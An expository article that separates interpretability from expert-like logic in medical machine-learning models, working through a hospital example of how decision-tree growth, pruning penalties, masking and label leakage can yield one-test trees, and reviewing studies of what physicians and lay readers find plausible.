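# Interpretability and Logic as Separate Criteria for Judging a Model's Explanations

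## What is the difference between a model an expert can follow and one that reasons as an expert does?

Interpretability and logic are two criteria for judging how a machine-learning model arrives at its output. Interpretability is how well a person can follow the model's reasoning from inputs to output. Logic is how closely that reasoning matches that of experts in the field. A small example can show that the two differ, though much writing on medical AI treats them as a single quality.

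Suppose a model diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if a patient's blood lactate is above 2 millimoles per litre, and rules it out otherwise. A physician would understand this rule at once and could apply it from memory, but would never diagnose sepsis that way. Lactate also rises after a seizure or hard exercise, and some patients with sepsis have a normal level, so a physician also checks temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count, and considers where an infection might be. The model is about as interpretable as a model can be, but it does badly on logic.

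A predictive model is a rule, usually one that a computer has worked out from past cases, that takes facts about a new case (the inputs) and returns a guess about something unknown (the output), such as a diagnosis. A decision tree is a predictive model made up of a sequence of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to the output. The sepsis model is a tree with only one question, about the result of a single diagnostic test. An explanation is an account of how a model reached its output. A small tree can serve as its own explanation, but a model with millions of internal numbers needs a separate one, often produced with a second program. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish interpretability, which is a property of the model, from explainability, which is a set of methods for models that aren't interpretable.

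Reading a decision tree takes no training in statistics. *Exploiting Machine Learning Technologies to Study the Compound Effects of Serum Creatinine* describes how to read one that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care. The reader starts at the top question and follows the branches that fit the patient to a final box, which is red if the tree predicts the injury and green if it doesn't. Each box on the way also shows how many past patients with and without the injury met the same conditions.

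Being a tree does not guarantee interpretability, though, because trees can grow. *Imbalanced target prediction with pattern discovery on clinical data repositories* reports a tree, trained on real clinical data, that ran to 228 lines, and the paper rules out models of that kind as unusable for clinicians. Even a path that a person can trace may give a wrong idea of what mattered. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), the path through a tree can contain any number of questions that were not needed to settle the verdict. (The "logic" of that title is formal logic, the mathematics of valid inference. Logic as a criterion for models is something else. A physician's thinking about sepsis includes rules of thumb and rough judgments of likelihood, and a model that matches them does well on logic.)

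A model's "reasoning" here means which inputs affect its output and how they combine. To judge its logic, we have to know which inputs experts would use and how they would combine them. The closest published notion is "expert alignment", which *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which the claims in an explanation reflect "the concepts, evidence, and inference patterns that domain experts consider relevant".

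### Four combinations

| | Reasoning matches that of experts | Reasoning does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to follow** | A short tree that takes liver tests in the order physicians use | The one-test tree for sepsis |
| **Hard to follow** | A language model whose stated grounds for a sepsis warning are fever and a fast heart rate | A language model whose stated grounds for the same warning are the patient's age of 37 and visible distress |

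The liver example comes from *Permutation Decision Trees* (2023). Medical experts follow a set sequence of liver function tests, and a short tree that follows the same sequence satisfies both criteria. The paper adds that the usual tree-building algorithms are not guaranteed to produce that order.

Some real trees come close to using a single test. *Effective Classification and Gene Expression Profiling for the Facioscapulohumeral Muscular Dystrophy* presents a tree for an inherited muscle disease whose main test is the activity of one gene, *KPNA2*. That test separates 13 of the 14 patients from the remaining patient and all 18 healthy people. A second gene identifies the remaining patient. A third, *LAMP1*, also differs markedly between patients and healthy people, but the tree works without it. Anyone can read the tree, and it fits the 32 people almost perfectly, but we can't tell from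 its readability or fit whether a neurologist would want to set *LAMP1* aside.

The two language models in the bottom row come from an illustration by Havaldar and colleagues. Both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One explanation relies on features that clinicians would not prioritize, the other on a temperature of 102°F, an elevated heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a checklist for inflammation throughout the body. Nobody can trace how either model computed its answer, so a reader has only the explanation to judge. The bottom row is therefore less certain than the top, because a language model's description of its reasoning may be wrong, while a reader can see a short tree's reasoning directly.

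Logic also comes in degrees. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donor organs. It uses legitimate factors and weighs them properly, except that a patient who drives a red sports car has a chance of fair allocation one tenth lower. They argue that understanding this rule would reduce trust in it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, make much the same point about interpretable models in general, which let users decide whether to trust them and may well lead users to decide against it. Readers can find the sports car exception because the rule is transparent, whereas the same flaw in an opaque model could go unnoticed for years.

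### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

Three other properties are easy to confuse with these two. Accuracy is how often the model's output is right. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader.

Any of the five can change while the rest hold still. Take a short tree that comes with a written explanation:

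- **Interpretability** falls if a programmer recasts the tree as a dense formula with identical outputs and attaches the same explanation.
- **Logic** falls if the tree relies on some stand-in for the test a physician would order, one that happens to track it in that hospital's records; a lay reader may find the new explanation just as convincing.
- **Accuracy** falls if the same tree moves to a hospital whose patients are different.
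- **Faithfulness** falls if someone swaps the true explanation for an invented one that is equally persuasive.
- **Plausibility** changes if the same explanation goes to a reader who is harder to convince.

Models are often accurate without being logical. This is called the "Clever Hans" phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. Rudin and colleagues write that black box models, which are too complicated or too secret for anyone to understand, often predict the right answer for the wrong reason. Such a model performs excellently in training but poorly in practice.

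Rudin and colleagues illustrate a failure of faithfulness with COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, found that race was an important variable in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race other than through age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider that inference faulty because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They say that COMPAS's dependence on race remains unclear.

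Models that differ greatly in interpretability can produce explanations that experts find similarly plausible. In *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025) showed 11 medical practitioners explanations of predictions about a liver disease. Some explanations came from a decision tree and others from a random forest, a large collection of trees whose combined output no person could trace. The practitioners' perception of the explanations did not differ significantly between the two models, though 11 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Both kinds of explanation also had the same layout, with a plot of how much each feature raised or lowered the risk and a few sentences of text. Much of what the practitioners judged was therefore a presentation that an opaque model can have as easily as a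 transparent one.

### What the literature calls them

The distinction between interpretability and logic is old, though these names for it are not standard. An early version appears in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011), which assesses classification models on three separate criteria: accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability. Comprehensibility corresponds to interpretability. Justifiability, the degree to which a model respects constraints drawn from existing knowledge of the field, is closest to logic. Martens and colleagues proposed a way to measure justifiability and tried the measure on credit scoring and on predicting which customers will leave a company.

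The constraints can be hard, meaning a justifiable model must obey them, or soft, meaning it should. Some apply to one variable at a time. For example, a monotonicity constraint requires that increasing an input move the prediction in only one direction, so a higher income must never raise a loan applicant's predicted risk when everything else is equal. Other constraints set a preference among groups of variables.

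Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, turned these ideas into comparative definitions, and added plausibility, which they went on to test in experiments with paid online participants:

- One model is more *comprehensible* than another if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases.
- One model is more *justifiable* than another if it violates fewer constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes.
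- One model is more *plausible* than another if a user is more likely to accept it.

The definition of comprehensibility is close to that of simulatability, which is whether a person can work out the model's output by hand from its inputs. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver et al.) notes the practical benefit that experts can classify cases without a computer.

Fürnkranz and colleagues show that a model can be comprehensible without being justifiable. Their example is a model that predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anybody can apply it, but it conflicts with what everyone knows about weather. They also show that a rule can be justifiable without being plausible. One rule in their paper predicts a high quality of living for cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and another predicts it for cities with at least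 one musical record made there and at least 22 companies or organizations. Both are easy to apply and neither contradicts anything known about cities, but users rated the Olympic rule highly and the other poorly.

Justifiability falls short of logic in one respect, because it counts violations and a model can avoid them by using very little evidence. The one-test tree for sepsis breaks no monotonicity constraint, since higher lactate does make sepsis more likely. Its fault is that it leaves out all the other evidence, which counts as a violation only if somebody has written a constraint requiring that evidence. Fürnkranz and colleagues seem to want the stronger criterion. They remark that a model that labels every case positive would hardly be justifiable, yet such a model uses no inputs and so cannot use one wrongly.

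They also hold that a model must be comprehensible to be justifiable, because a person has to understand a model before checking it against what is already known. If that were true, the lower left cell of the table would be empty. But their reason supports only a weaker claim about checking whether a model is justifiable. A model can satisfy or violate a constraint even if nobody can read it. A person can also check some constraints without reading the model, by raising one input, leaving the others alone, and watching which way the prediction moves. Still, an opaque model doesn't allow the quick and complete check that a short tree does.

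Researchers also classify agreement with existing knowledge differently. Fürnkranz and colleagues count it as one aspect of interpretability, which they call "epistemic", alongside a "syntactic" aspect that covers understanding the model. They build on a 2016 grouping of terms by Bibal and Frénay, who had kept justifiability as a related but different concept. The choice matters little as long as an author reports the two aspects separately. If one word covers both, a reader cannot tell which of them a model has.

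Rudin and colleagues' definition of an interpretable model joins them on purpose. Such a model, they write, obeys a set of constraints specific to its domain that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. In mathematical form, the task is to choose the model $f$ that minimizes

$$E(f) + C \, P(f)$$

where $E(f)$ is the model's average error over the training cases, $P(f)$ is a penalty that is larger for models that are less interpretable, and the number $C$ sets how much accuracy one would give up for a lower penalty. Hard constraints may apply on top. Their list of possible penalties and constraints includes sparsity, which roughly means using few variables and mostly helps a person follow the model. It also includes monotonicity, the laws of physics and preferences among variables, which bring the model into line with what the field knows. For someone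 building a model this is a sensible arrangement, since an engineer can impose whatever the domain calls for in one procedure. It is less useful for judging a finished model, because a low penalty might come from brevity alone.

"Justifiability" and "logic" also have other meanings in this literature. Babic and colleagues use "justifiability" in an ethical sense, for whether the benefits and harms of using a model have an acceptable moral justification, and they argue that a reliable model can meet that standard even if nobody understands it. "The logic of a model" very often means only how the model works. For example, a survey in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (2022) included the question "How interpretable do you find the logic in decision trees?", with answers on a scale from 0 for "black box" to 10 for "fully transparent", so a rule that no doctor would endorse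 could score 10.

Clinical papers still tend to ask for both qualities together. In *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for groups of cancer patients who gain most from a drug, and they require interpretable results that are "both understandable and logically sound for practicing clinicians". They summarize the groups with a decision tree because, they argue, clinicians can easily assess whether a tree agrees with clinical reasoning. That is a good reason to use a tree, but a tree that is easy to check may still disagree with clinical reasoning.

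Other papers assume this agreement. *Machine Learning to Tailor Intermittent Fasting for Blood Pressure Improvement* treats two qualities of its tree as interpretability, its transparency and its resemblance to how clinicians assess patients, from broad categories to finer ones. *Interpretable Clinical Decision-Making Application for Etiological Diagnosis of Ventricular Tachycardia* likewise finds the visual form of a tree closer to how clinicians judge. Almost any tree with more than one question has that form, whatever its questions are about, so the resemblance is weak evidence that a clinician would choose the same tests. *Permutation Decision Trees* goes further and calls a tree interpretable for an expert when it fits the expert's order of testing. A tree with the same liver tests in another order would be just as easy to read, but it would lack logic.

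Merging interpretability and logic matters most when it produces a single score. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) computes an overall interpretability score from several components. One covers logic and takes into account whether the features behind a prediction are those clinicians would expect, such as hemoglobin and ferritin for iron deficiency. Another covers interpretability, meaning how comprehensible the model's structure is, and another covers faithfulness, meaning how accurately explanations of single predictions represent the model's behavior. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition*, which deals with diagnostic systems for children, scores interpretability from 0 to 1 and counts 0.85 or more as high. Its five dimensions include how traceable the diagnostic logic is and how well the system matches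 the basis on which pediatricians decide. Two systems could both score 0.7, one because doctors can trace its steps and the other because it relies on the evidence pediatricians use, and a hospital that had only the score could not tell them apart.

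## How does a readable tree come to use only one diagnostic test?

People seldom set out to build a tree that uses only one test, but the usual procedures for building decision trees can produce one even from records that contain several useful tests. A program first grows the tree by adding questions one at a time, then prunes it by removing branches that do not improve its predictions enough to justify their size. A useful test may never be added during growth, or it may be removed during pruning.

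Suppose a hospital has the records of 2,000 patients, 1,000 of whom had a certain disease. Test A was positive in 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the well ones. Tests B and C were each positive in 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the well ones. The tests are independent given the disease, which means that among ill patients the result of one test doesn't help predict the others, and the same is true among well patients.

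### Growing the tree

The program starts with all the patients in one group and looks for the question that best separates the ill from the well. For this it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is entropy, which for a group in which a share $p$ of the patients are ill is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when half the group is ill and 0 when everyone has the same diagnosis. A test splits a group of $n$ patients into $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, with shares $p_+$ and $p_-$ of ill patients. Its information gain is the resulting fall in average entropy:

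$$\text{gain} = H(p) - \frac{n_+}{n}H(p_+) - \frac{n_-}{n}H(p_-)$$

Test A produces one group with 900 ill and 100 well patients and another with 100 ill and 900 well. Each group has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Tests B and C would each gain only 0.278 bits. The program therefore puts A at the top of the tree and repeats the search separately among the A-positives and the A-negatives. It stops dividing a group when all its patients have the same diagnosis, when no remaining test can divide them, or when the group meets a stopping rule the user has set.

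This procedure is called greedy because it picks the best available question at each point and never revises an earlier choice. CART and C4.5, the best-known tree-building programs, both work this way. *Decision Tree Induction Systems* (2013) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, picking the test with the highest gain amounts to looking one split ahead. The alternative is to compare whole trees. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) calculate in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that 20 yes-or-no variables allow about 940 million trees up to three questions deep, and about 9 × 10<sup>28</sup> up to four deep.

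### Why one split ahead is not far enough

Test A alone classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 patients correctly, or 90%. Of the 1,000 patients who test positive on A, 900 are ill. If B is also positive, the probability of illness rises from 90% to 97% (720 of 740 patients). If B is negative, it falls to 69% (180 of 260). Both figures are above one half, so the tree predicts "ill" either way, though a physician might well treat the two groups differently. B adds 0.105 bits of information here without correcting any errors, and the same is true of C.

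The two tests together do change a verdict:

| Result of B | Result of C | Ill | Well | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 576 | 4 | Ill |
| Positive | Negative | 144 | 16 | Ill |
| Negative | Positive | 144 | 16 | Ill |
| Negative | Negative | 36 | 64 | Well |

In the last row, changing the verdict from "ill" to "well" reduces errors by 28, from 64 to 36. Among the A-negatives with both B and C positive, 64 patients are ill and 36 are well, so changing that verdict from "well" to "ill" also results in 28 fewer errors. Total errors fall from 200 to 144, and accuracy rises to 92.8%. The resulting tree takes a majority vote of the three tests.

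A greedy program that chose its questions by counting errors would stop at the A-positives, with 100 errors among them. Splitting this group by B would leave 20 errors among the B-positives and 80 among the B-negatives, which is still 100, and splitting it by C would do no better. Yet if the program split the group by B first, C would then cut the 80 errors among the B-negatives to 52. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) proves that, in general, a split leaves the number of errors on the training data unchanged whenever both new groups keep the majority diagnosis of the old one.

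Entropy avoids this problem because it changes whenever the proportions change. B gains 0.105 bits among the A-positives, which is enough for the program to add it, and C then gains 0.239 bits among the B-negatives. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with trees up to four questions deep on 109 datasets. Greedy programs were significantly more accurate on new cases when they used entropy or a similar measure than when they counted errors. For programs that searched for the best whole tree, counting errors worked better. Entropy therefore helps more by compensating for greedy programs' failure to look ahead than by better measuring what a tree is meant to achieve.

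Suppose a disease affects people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, but not those who carry both or neither. If half of all people carry each variant, independently of the other, then the disease affects half of those with a given variant and half of those without it. Testing for one variant therefore doesn't help diagnose the disease, but testing for both determines who has it. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses data of this kind, known as XOR data, to test programs that build trees. It shows that a greedy program, which chooses each split by its immediate benefit, can pick an irrelevant variable over either relevant one, while a program that looks two splits ahead finds the pair.

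Looking further ahead takes more computing because the program must try further splits beneath every candidate split (*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, 2026). How much it helps depends on the data. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove that for some data a greedy tree does little better than chance while their lookahead method is almost perfect. On real data the difference is usually modest. They cite earlier comparisons in which the best possible trees beat greedy ones by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 on some datasets. The 2.8-point difference in the hospital example is therefore a little above the average.

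### Pruning and penalties on size

Most current programs grow trees with entropy or a similar measure, so they would include B and C at first. They are more likely to drop these tests later, when they prune the tree.

A tree that keeps dividing patients will eventually fit accidents of the records, such as a group of two people who happen to share a diagnosis. One precaution is to stop early, for instance when the best gain, multiplied by the share of patients in the group, is below some threshold. B's gain of 0.105 bits applies to half the patients, so any threshold above 0.052 would end the tree at A. *Understanding Random Forests* describes early stopping as unsatisfactory in general, because a group that meets the stopping rule may have useful splits further down, and reports that growing the full tree and then pruning it usually gives better results.

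Pruning needs a price for size. Hu and colleagues use the same kind of penalized score as Rudin and colleagues' definition of an interpretable model, with the number of leaves, or final boxes, as the penalty:

$$R(T) = \text{error}(T) + \lambda \times \text{leaves}(T)$$

Here the error is the share of patients the tree $T$ misclassifies, and the user chooses $\lambda$, the penalty for each leaf. The best tree has the lowest score. The tree that uses only A has two leaves and scores $0.10 + 2\lambda$. The majority-vote tree needs six leaves and scores $0.072 + 6\lambda$. Its four extra leaves prevent an average of 14 errors each among the 2,000 patients, so it scores better only if $\lambda$ is below 0.007. A tree with no tests has one leaf and scores $0.5 + \lambda$, which is better than the one-test tree only if $\lambda$ is above 0.4.

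For every penalty between 0.007 and 0.4, the one-test tree is the best possible tree by this measure. Greedy search is not the cause, because a program that compared every possible tree would return the same one under the penalty the user set. The break-even penalty of 0.007 is not unusually small, since Babbar and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.02 in their main comparisons. The majority-vote tree has the better (lower) score when $\lambda$ is 0.001, at 0.078 against 0.102, and the one-test tree has the better score when $\lambda$ is 0.02, at 0.14 against 0.192.

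Hu and colleagues allow for pairs like B and C. Their program may still keep a split that reduces error by less than its penalty, provided that it goes on to split at least one of the new groups. This prevents the program from rejecting B before it has tried C, but the two splits together must still reduce error enough to offset the penalty for the leaves they add. *MurTree* (2020) applies a similar penalty to questions instead of leaves, with the idea that a new question should remove at least a chosen number of errors.

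Pruning a finished tree applies the same arithmetic in reverse. A standard method, which scikit-learn, a widely used software library, includes, removes the "weakest link" first. For a branch that starts at group $t$ and has $L$ leaves, the strength of the link is

$$\alpha = \frac{R_{\text{leaf}}(t) - R_{\text{branch}}(t)}{L - 1}$$

Here $R_{\text{leaf}}(t)$ is the branch's contribution to the error if the program collapses it into a single leaf, and $R_{\text{branch}}(t)$ is its contribution as it stands. Among the A-positives, the branch containing B and C has three leaves and reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.036, so $\alpha$ is 0.014 / 2 = 0.007. A user who prunes every branch with $\alpha$ below 0.01 removes both tests at once. scikit-learn's version instead adds up the impurity of the leaves (entropy or a similar quantity), so it counts B as some improvement even where B changes no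 verdict.

C4.5 prunes differently, replacing each group's observed errors with a pessimistic estimate that adds a proportionally larger margin to smaller groups. Under van der Linden and colleagues' formula, the undivided A-positives count as about 107 errors. Dividing the group by B alone raises the total to about 109, so C4.5 removes B. If C also divides the B-negatives, the total drops to about 83 and C4.5 keeps both tests.

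The result therefore depends heavily on whether C is present when the program evaluates B, and a depth limit can ensure that it isn't. If the user allows at most two questions on any path, no tree for these patients does better than 90%, and the simplest tree that reaches 90% uses only A. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) notes that choosing splits one at a time is especially harmful when a tree has to be shallow.

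Users often impose these limits to make trees interpretable. Babbar and colleagues treat a small number of leaves as the main thing that makes a tree interpretable, and cite evidence that people understand such trees better. The penalty therefore makes the tree more interpretable, but in the hospital example the tree also loses some of its logic. The formula adds the same penalty for a leaf that fits an accident of the data as for one that captures a combination of findings every specialist knows.

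A small tree can still be a good one. Van der Linden and colleagues found that searching for the best whole tree gave trees that were, on average, both smaller and more accurate than greedy ones, so some tests in a greedy tree only repair a poor choice higher up. But they measured size and accuracy, not whether the remaining tests were the ones an expert would choose. Kononenko writes in *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis* that pruning "drastically reduces the tree sizes" and leaves paths with only a few tests, which are the most informative ones but which physicians have often found too little to go on.

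### Masking

The tree leaves out B and C even though they add information to A. It leaves out other tests because they add nothing once A is in the tree. Suppose the records also contain test D, which measures the same substance as A with slightly worse equipment. D repeats A's result except for random mistakes in 1.25% of patients, so it is right 89% of the time. At the top of the tree D would gain 0.500 bits, far more than B, but A gains 0.531, so the program picks A. After that, D gains nothing, because its result is related to the disease only through A's result. The finished tree doesn't show that D was nearly as good as A.

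This effect is called masking. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) describes a variable that never enters the tree because it is slightly worse than another. It would appear irrelevant in a ranking based on the tree, yet would become very relevant if the other variable were removed. The paper adds that masking does not harm the tree's performance on the data in hand, which is true of D, but it can harm the tree's logic. A physician might prefer D because it is cheaper or safer, or might order both tests to guard against a laboratory error, yet the tree leaves D out only because of a difference of one percentage point.

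Tests that measure different things can also overlap. B's information gain is 0.278 bits by itself but only 0.105 once A is known, because ill patients tend to be positive on both. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* explains that information gain, when applied to each variable separately, overrates variables that share information and underrates those that are useful only in combination. Both problems apply to B, because its overlap with A shrinks its gain and its value in changing verdicts depends on C.

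To look for masked tests, the program can simply search, at each question in the tree, for a question about another variable that divides the patients most similarly. *Boosted decision trees* calls this a surrogate split and recommends it for patients whose result on the chosen test is missing. In the example, D would appear as the surrogate for A, so a reader would at least learn that there had been a choice. B would not appear as the surrogate if D were available, even though B is the test that could improve the verdicts.

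### Small samples

With 2,000 patients, the group that is positive on A and negative on B and C has 100 members, enough to show that most of them are well. With only 100 patients, it would have about five. If it has exactly five, there is a 25% chance that most of them happen to be ill. B and C would then correct no errors among the A-positives, and any pruning method that counts errors would remove both tests. Many users also set a minimum number of patients per leaf. A minimum of ten would rule out the five-patient group whatever its members' diagnoses.

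A tree can also stop growing because the sample is small and no errors remain to correct. In the tree for facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy, two genes are enough to separate all 32 people, so the tree doesn't use the remaining gene, *LAMP1*. With a few hundred people, the first two genes would probably have misclassified some, and a third might have helped to classify them correctly.

Masking also becomes less predictable with fewer patients. The difference between A and D is about 20 correct diagnoses among 2,000 patients but only one among 100. In the smaller group, which test is at the top of the tree may depend on a single patient, so two hospitals with identical equipment could end up with trees that rely on different tests.

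More data would fix these problems, but not those caused by limiting the tree's size. Van der Linden and colleagues found that, under a fixed depth limit, greedy trees failed to match the best possible tree even as the number of training cases grew. In the hospital example, the break-even penalty would still be exactly 0.007 with two million patients in the same proportions.

### Labels that come from the test itself

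So far, the records have been correct about who was ill. But the "diagnosis" in a dataset is often the output of a rule, and that rule may use one of the tests the program can choose from. Suppose the hospital had recorded patients as ill whenever they tested positive on A. Test A would then gain the full 1 bit, both groups would be uniform, and the tree would stop growing after one question. It would match 100% of the records but still be right about only 90% of the patients.

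Changing how the tree is grown or pruned would not help, because A determines the label and B and C add no information about it. Testing the tree on new patients would not help either if their labels came from the same rule. This error is a form of data leakage, which *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* describes as making a model's performance look better than it is.

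*Label leakage unmasked* examines two public autism-screening datasets, which contain people's answers to short questionnaires and a label for autism risk based on the questionnaire score. A model that receives the answers or the score as inputs reproduces the scoring rule and provides no independent information about autism. If the score is available, a tree may need only one test on it.

The link between a model's inputs and its label can be less obvious. In *China-calibration-ready echocardiographic feature modeling for LVEF-derived dysfunction classification*, the label was an ejection fraction below 50%, meaning the heart's main chamber pumps out less than half its blood with each beat. The inputs included changes in the chamber's outline on ultrasound, which are close geometric proxies for ejection fraction. The model missed no cases and reached an area under the curve of 0.996, where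 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The paper calls this a textbook instance of circular prediction. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* warns of the same problem in research on ageing, where walking speed, grip strength and balance are often used both to define a functional deficit and to predict it.

A one-test tree is not always wrong in these cases. If "dysfunction" means an ejection fraction below 50%, a cardiologist would also check only the ejection fraction, so the tree matches expert reasoning. The problem arises when people read the label as something broader, such as heart failure, for which a cardiologist would also consider symptoms, blood tests and the patient's history. Neither the tree nor its accuracy shows which meaning the label has, so someone has to find out how the people who made the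 dataset decided who was ill.

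## Do experts object to models that use too few tests?

Physicians objected to decision trees with too few tests as early as the late 1980s, when researchers in Ljubljana built diagnostic trees from the records of the city's university medical center. The physicians had little trouble reading the trees. Kononenko, who worked on the project, recalls in a 2001 review that the tests near the top often matched what specialists already knew. But in many cases the physicians felt that a pruned tree described the diagnoses very poorly. Clinicians have raised similar objections in recent studies, though there is also good evidence that they like short explanations.

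### The Ljubljana studies

The Ljubljana group also tried naive Bayes, a method that uses every available test. It starts with how common each diagnosis is and adjusts that probability for each test result, on the "naive" assumption that the results are independent given the diagnosis. Kononenko, in *Semi-Naive Bayesian Classifier* (1991), reports that physicians preferred the explanations from naive Bayes to the if-then rules from a decision tree, and found them closer to the way they diagnose. The physicians said that they also add up the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

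The sum behind such an explanation is

$$-\log_2 P(C \mid V_1,\dots,V_n) = -\log_2 P(C) - \sum_i \big(-\log_2 P(C) + \log_2 P(C \mid V_i)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information still needed to establish diagnosis $C$ once the results $V_1$ to $V_n$ are known. The first term on the right is the number needed before any test. Each term in the sum is the information gain from one result, which is positive if the result makes $C$ more likely and negative if it makes $C$ less likely. (Unlike the information gain used to grow a tree, this one belongs to a single result in a single patient, so it can be negative.)

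One patient in the hospital example is positive on test A and negative on B and C. To compare the two diagnoses, we subtract each result's gain for "well" from its gain for "ill". For A this gives log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) − log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5), or +3.17 bits. B and C give −2 bits each. The total is −0.83 bits, or odds of 36 to 64 for "ill", so naive Bayes predicts "well". The tree that uses only A predicts "ill". A physician who reads the sum can see that negative results from two moderately good tests outweighed a positive result from one very good test.

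Kononenko's review prints a table of this kind for a patient recovering from a fracture of the femoral neck, just below the hip joint. The program predicted, correctly, that there would be no complications. Some of the lines were:

| Finding | Bits for (+) or against (−) "no complications" |
|---|---|
| Joint replacement together with anticoagulant drugs | +0.63 |
| State of health before the injury: "other" | +0.52 |
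| More than 10 days between injury and operation | +0.42 |
| Age 70 to 80 | +0.07 |
| Female | −0.19 |
| Fracture of type III on the Garden scale | −0.30 |
| Preventive antibiotics | −0.32 |

The full table has 15 lines, which add up to about one bit in favor of the prediction. It comes from a "semi-naive" version of the method, which can treat two findings as one if they depend on each other, as in the first line. A specialist can dispute any line separately. The third seems a likely candidate, because surgeons usually try to operate on hip fractures quickly, but the table counts a long delay as a good sign. So a model can use all the evidence and still use some of it in a way an expert would question.

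The review also grades trees "very good" for the transparency of their knowledge and "good" for their explanations of single decisions. Naive Bayes gets "good" for transparency and "very good" for explanations. The physicians apparently found trees easier to understand as a whole, but naive Bayes closer to their own reasoning.

This is weak evidence about experts in general. Kononenko says that the physicians' opinion of naive Bayes came from "long discussions", but doesn't say how many physicians there were or how many held each preference. The three physicians thanked in the 1991 paper for judging the explanations had also supplied and interpreted the data. One of them, Vlado Pirnat, co-wrote with Kononenko the 1989 study that both papers cite for the complaint about trees.

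The physicians may also have been responding to something other than the number of tests. Besides using more tests than the trees, Naive Bayes presented them as a list of weights instead of a rule, and it was often more accurate. In the 1991 paper it located 51% of primary tumors correctly, against 44% for the tree-building program, and it did better on breast cancer and rheumatology but worse on thyroid disease.

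In 1991, Kononenko also complained that if-then rules typically use too few attributes to classify reliably. Computer scientists soon disagreed about whether using so few attributes makes rules less accurate. Robert Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993) reported that on most of the datasets it examined, the best rule with a single attribute was about as accurate as the rules most learning programs produced. Tapio Elomaa replied in *In Defense of C4.5* (1994) that the remaining differences were small but significant, and questioned whether Holte's datasets were representative. In a 2013 position paper on comprehensible models, Alex Freitas raised a concern separate from accuracy, that users may distrust a very simple model.

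### Longer rules and lay readers

The physicians' first complaint, that the trees described the diagnoses poorly, may come from the difference between discriminative and characteristic rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate it with elephants. A discriminative rule, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant," is enough to tell elephants from other animals. A characteristic rule lists what elephants have in common, such as great weight, gray skin, big ears and tusks. Tree-building programs look for discriminative rules. A physician might agree that a single test separates the ill from the well and still think it describes very little of the disease.

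If experts do object to a rule that uses too few tests, it may help to show more evidence beside the rule without changing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe work from 2003 by Gamberger and Lavrač, who listed "supporting factors" next to learned rules. These were findings that the rules didn't use but that differed markedly between the groups. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors listed.

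Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested whether people in general find longer rules more plausible. They paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada seven cents per judgment to compare pairs of rules, usually one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases. In one pair, the short rule called a mushroom edible because of its odor. The long one relied on gill size, the surface of the stalk, the number of rings and the color of the spores. Workers gave their preference on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, 258 people made 1,002 judgments on four subjects:

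| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Movie ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. Workers preferred longer rules on two subjects and showed no clear preference for either length on the other two.

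Part of the preference may have come from a misunderstanding. In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, whereas a rule with "and" applies only to cases that meet every condition. The researchers repeated the experiment on mushrooms and cities with new workers, who first had to pass test questions about this meaning of "and". The correlation disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The harder quiz also excluded many more people (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the second group may have differed from the first in other ways.

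Another experiment suggests a further poor reason for liking long rules. When workers saw how often each movie rule was right and how many movies it covered, they favored rules with a higher success rate but gave no significant weight to the number of movies. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases but fit them more exactly, so people who judge rules this way will often prefer a long rule based on very little data.

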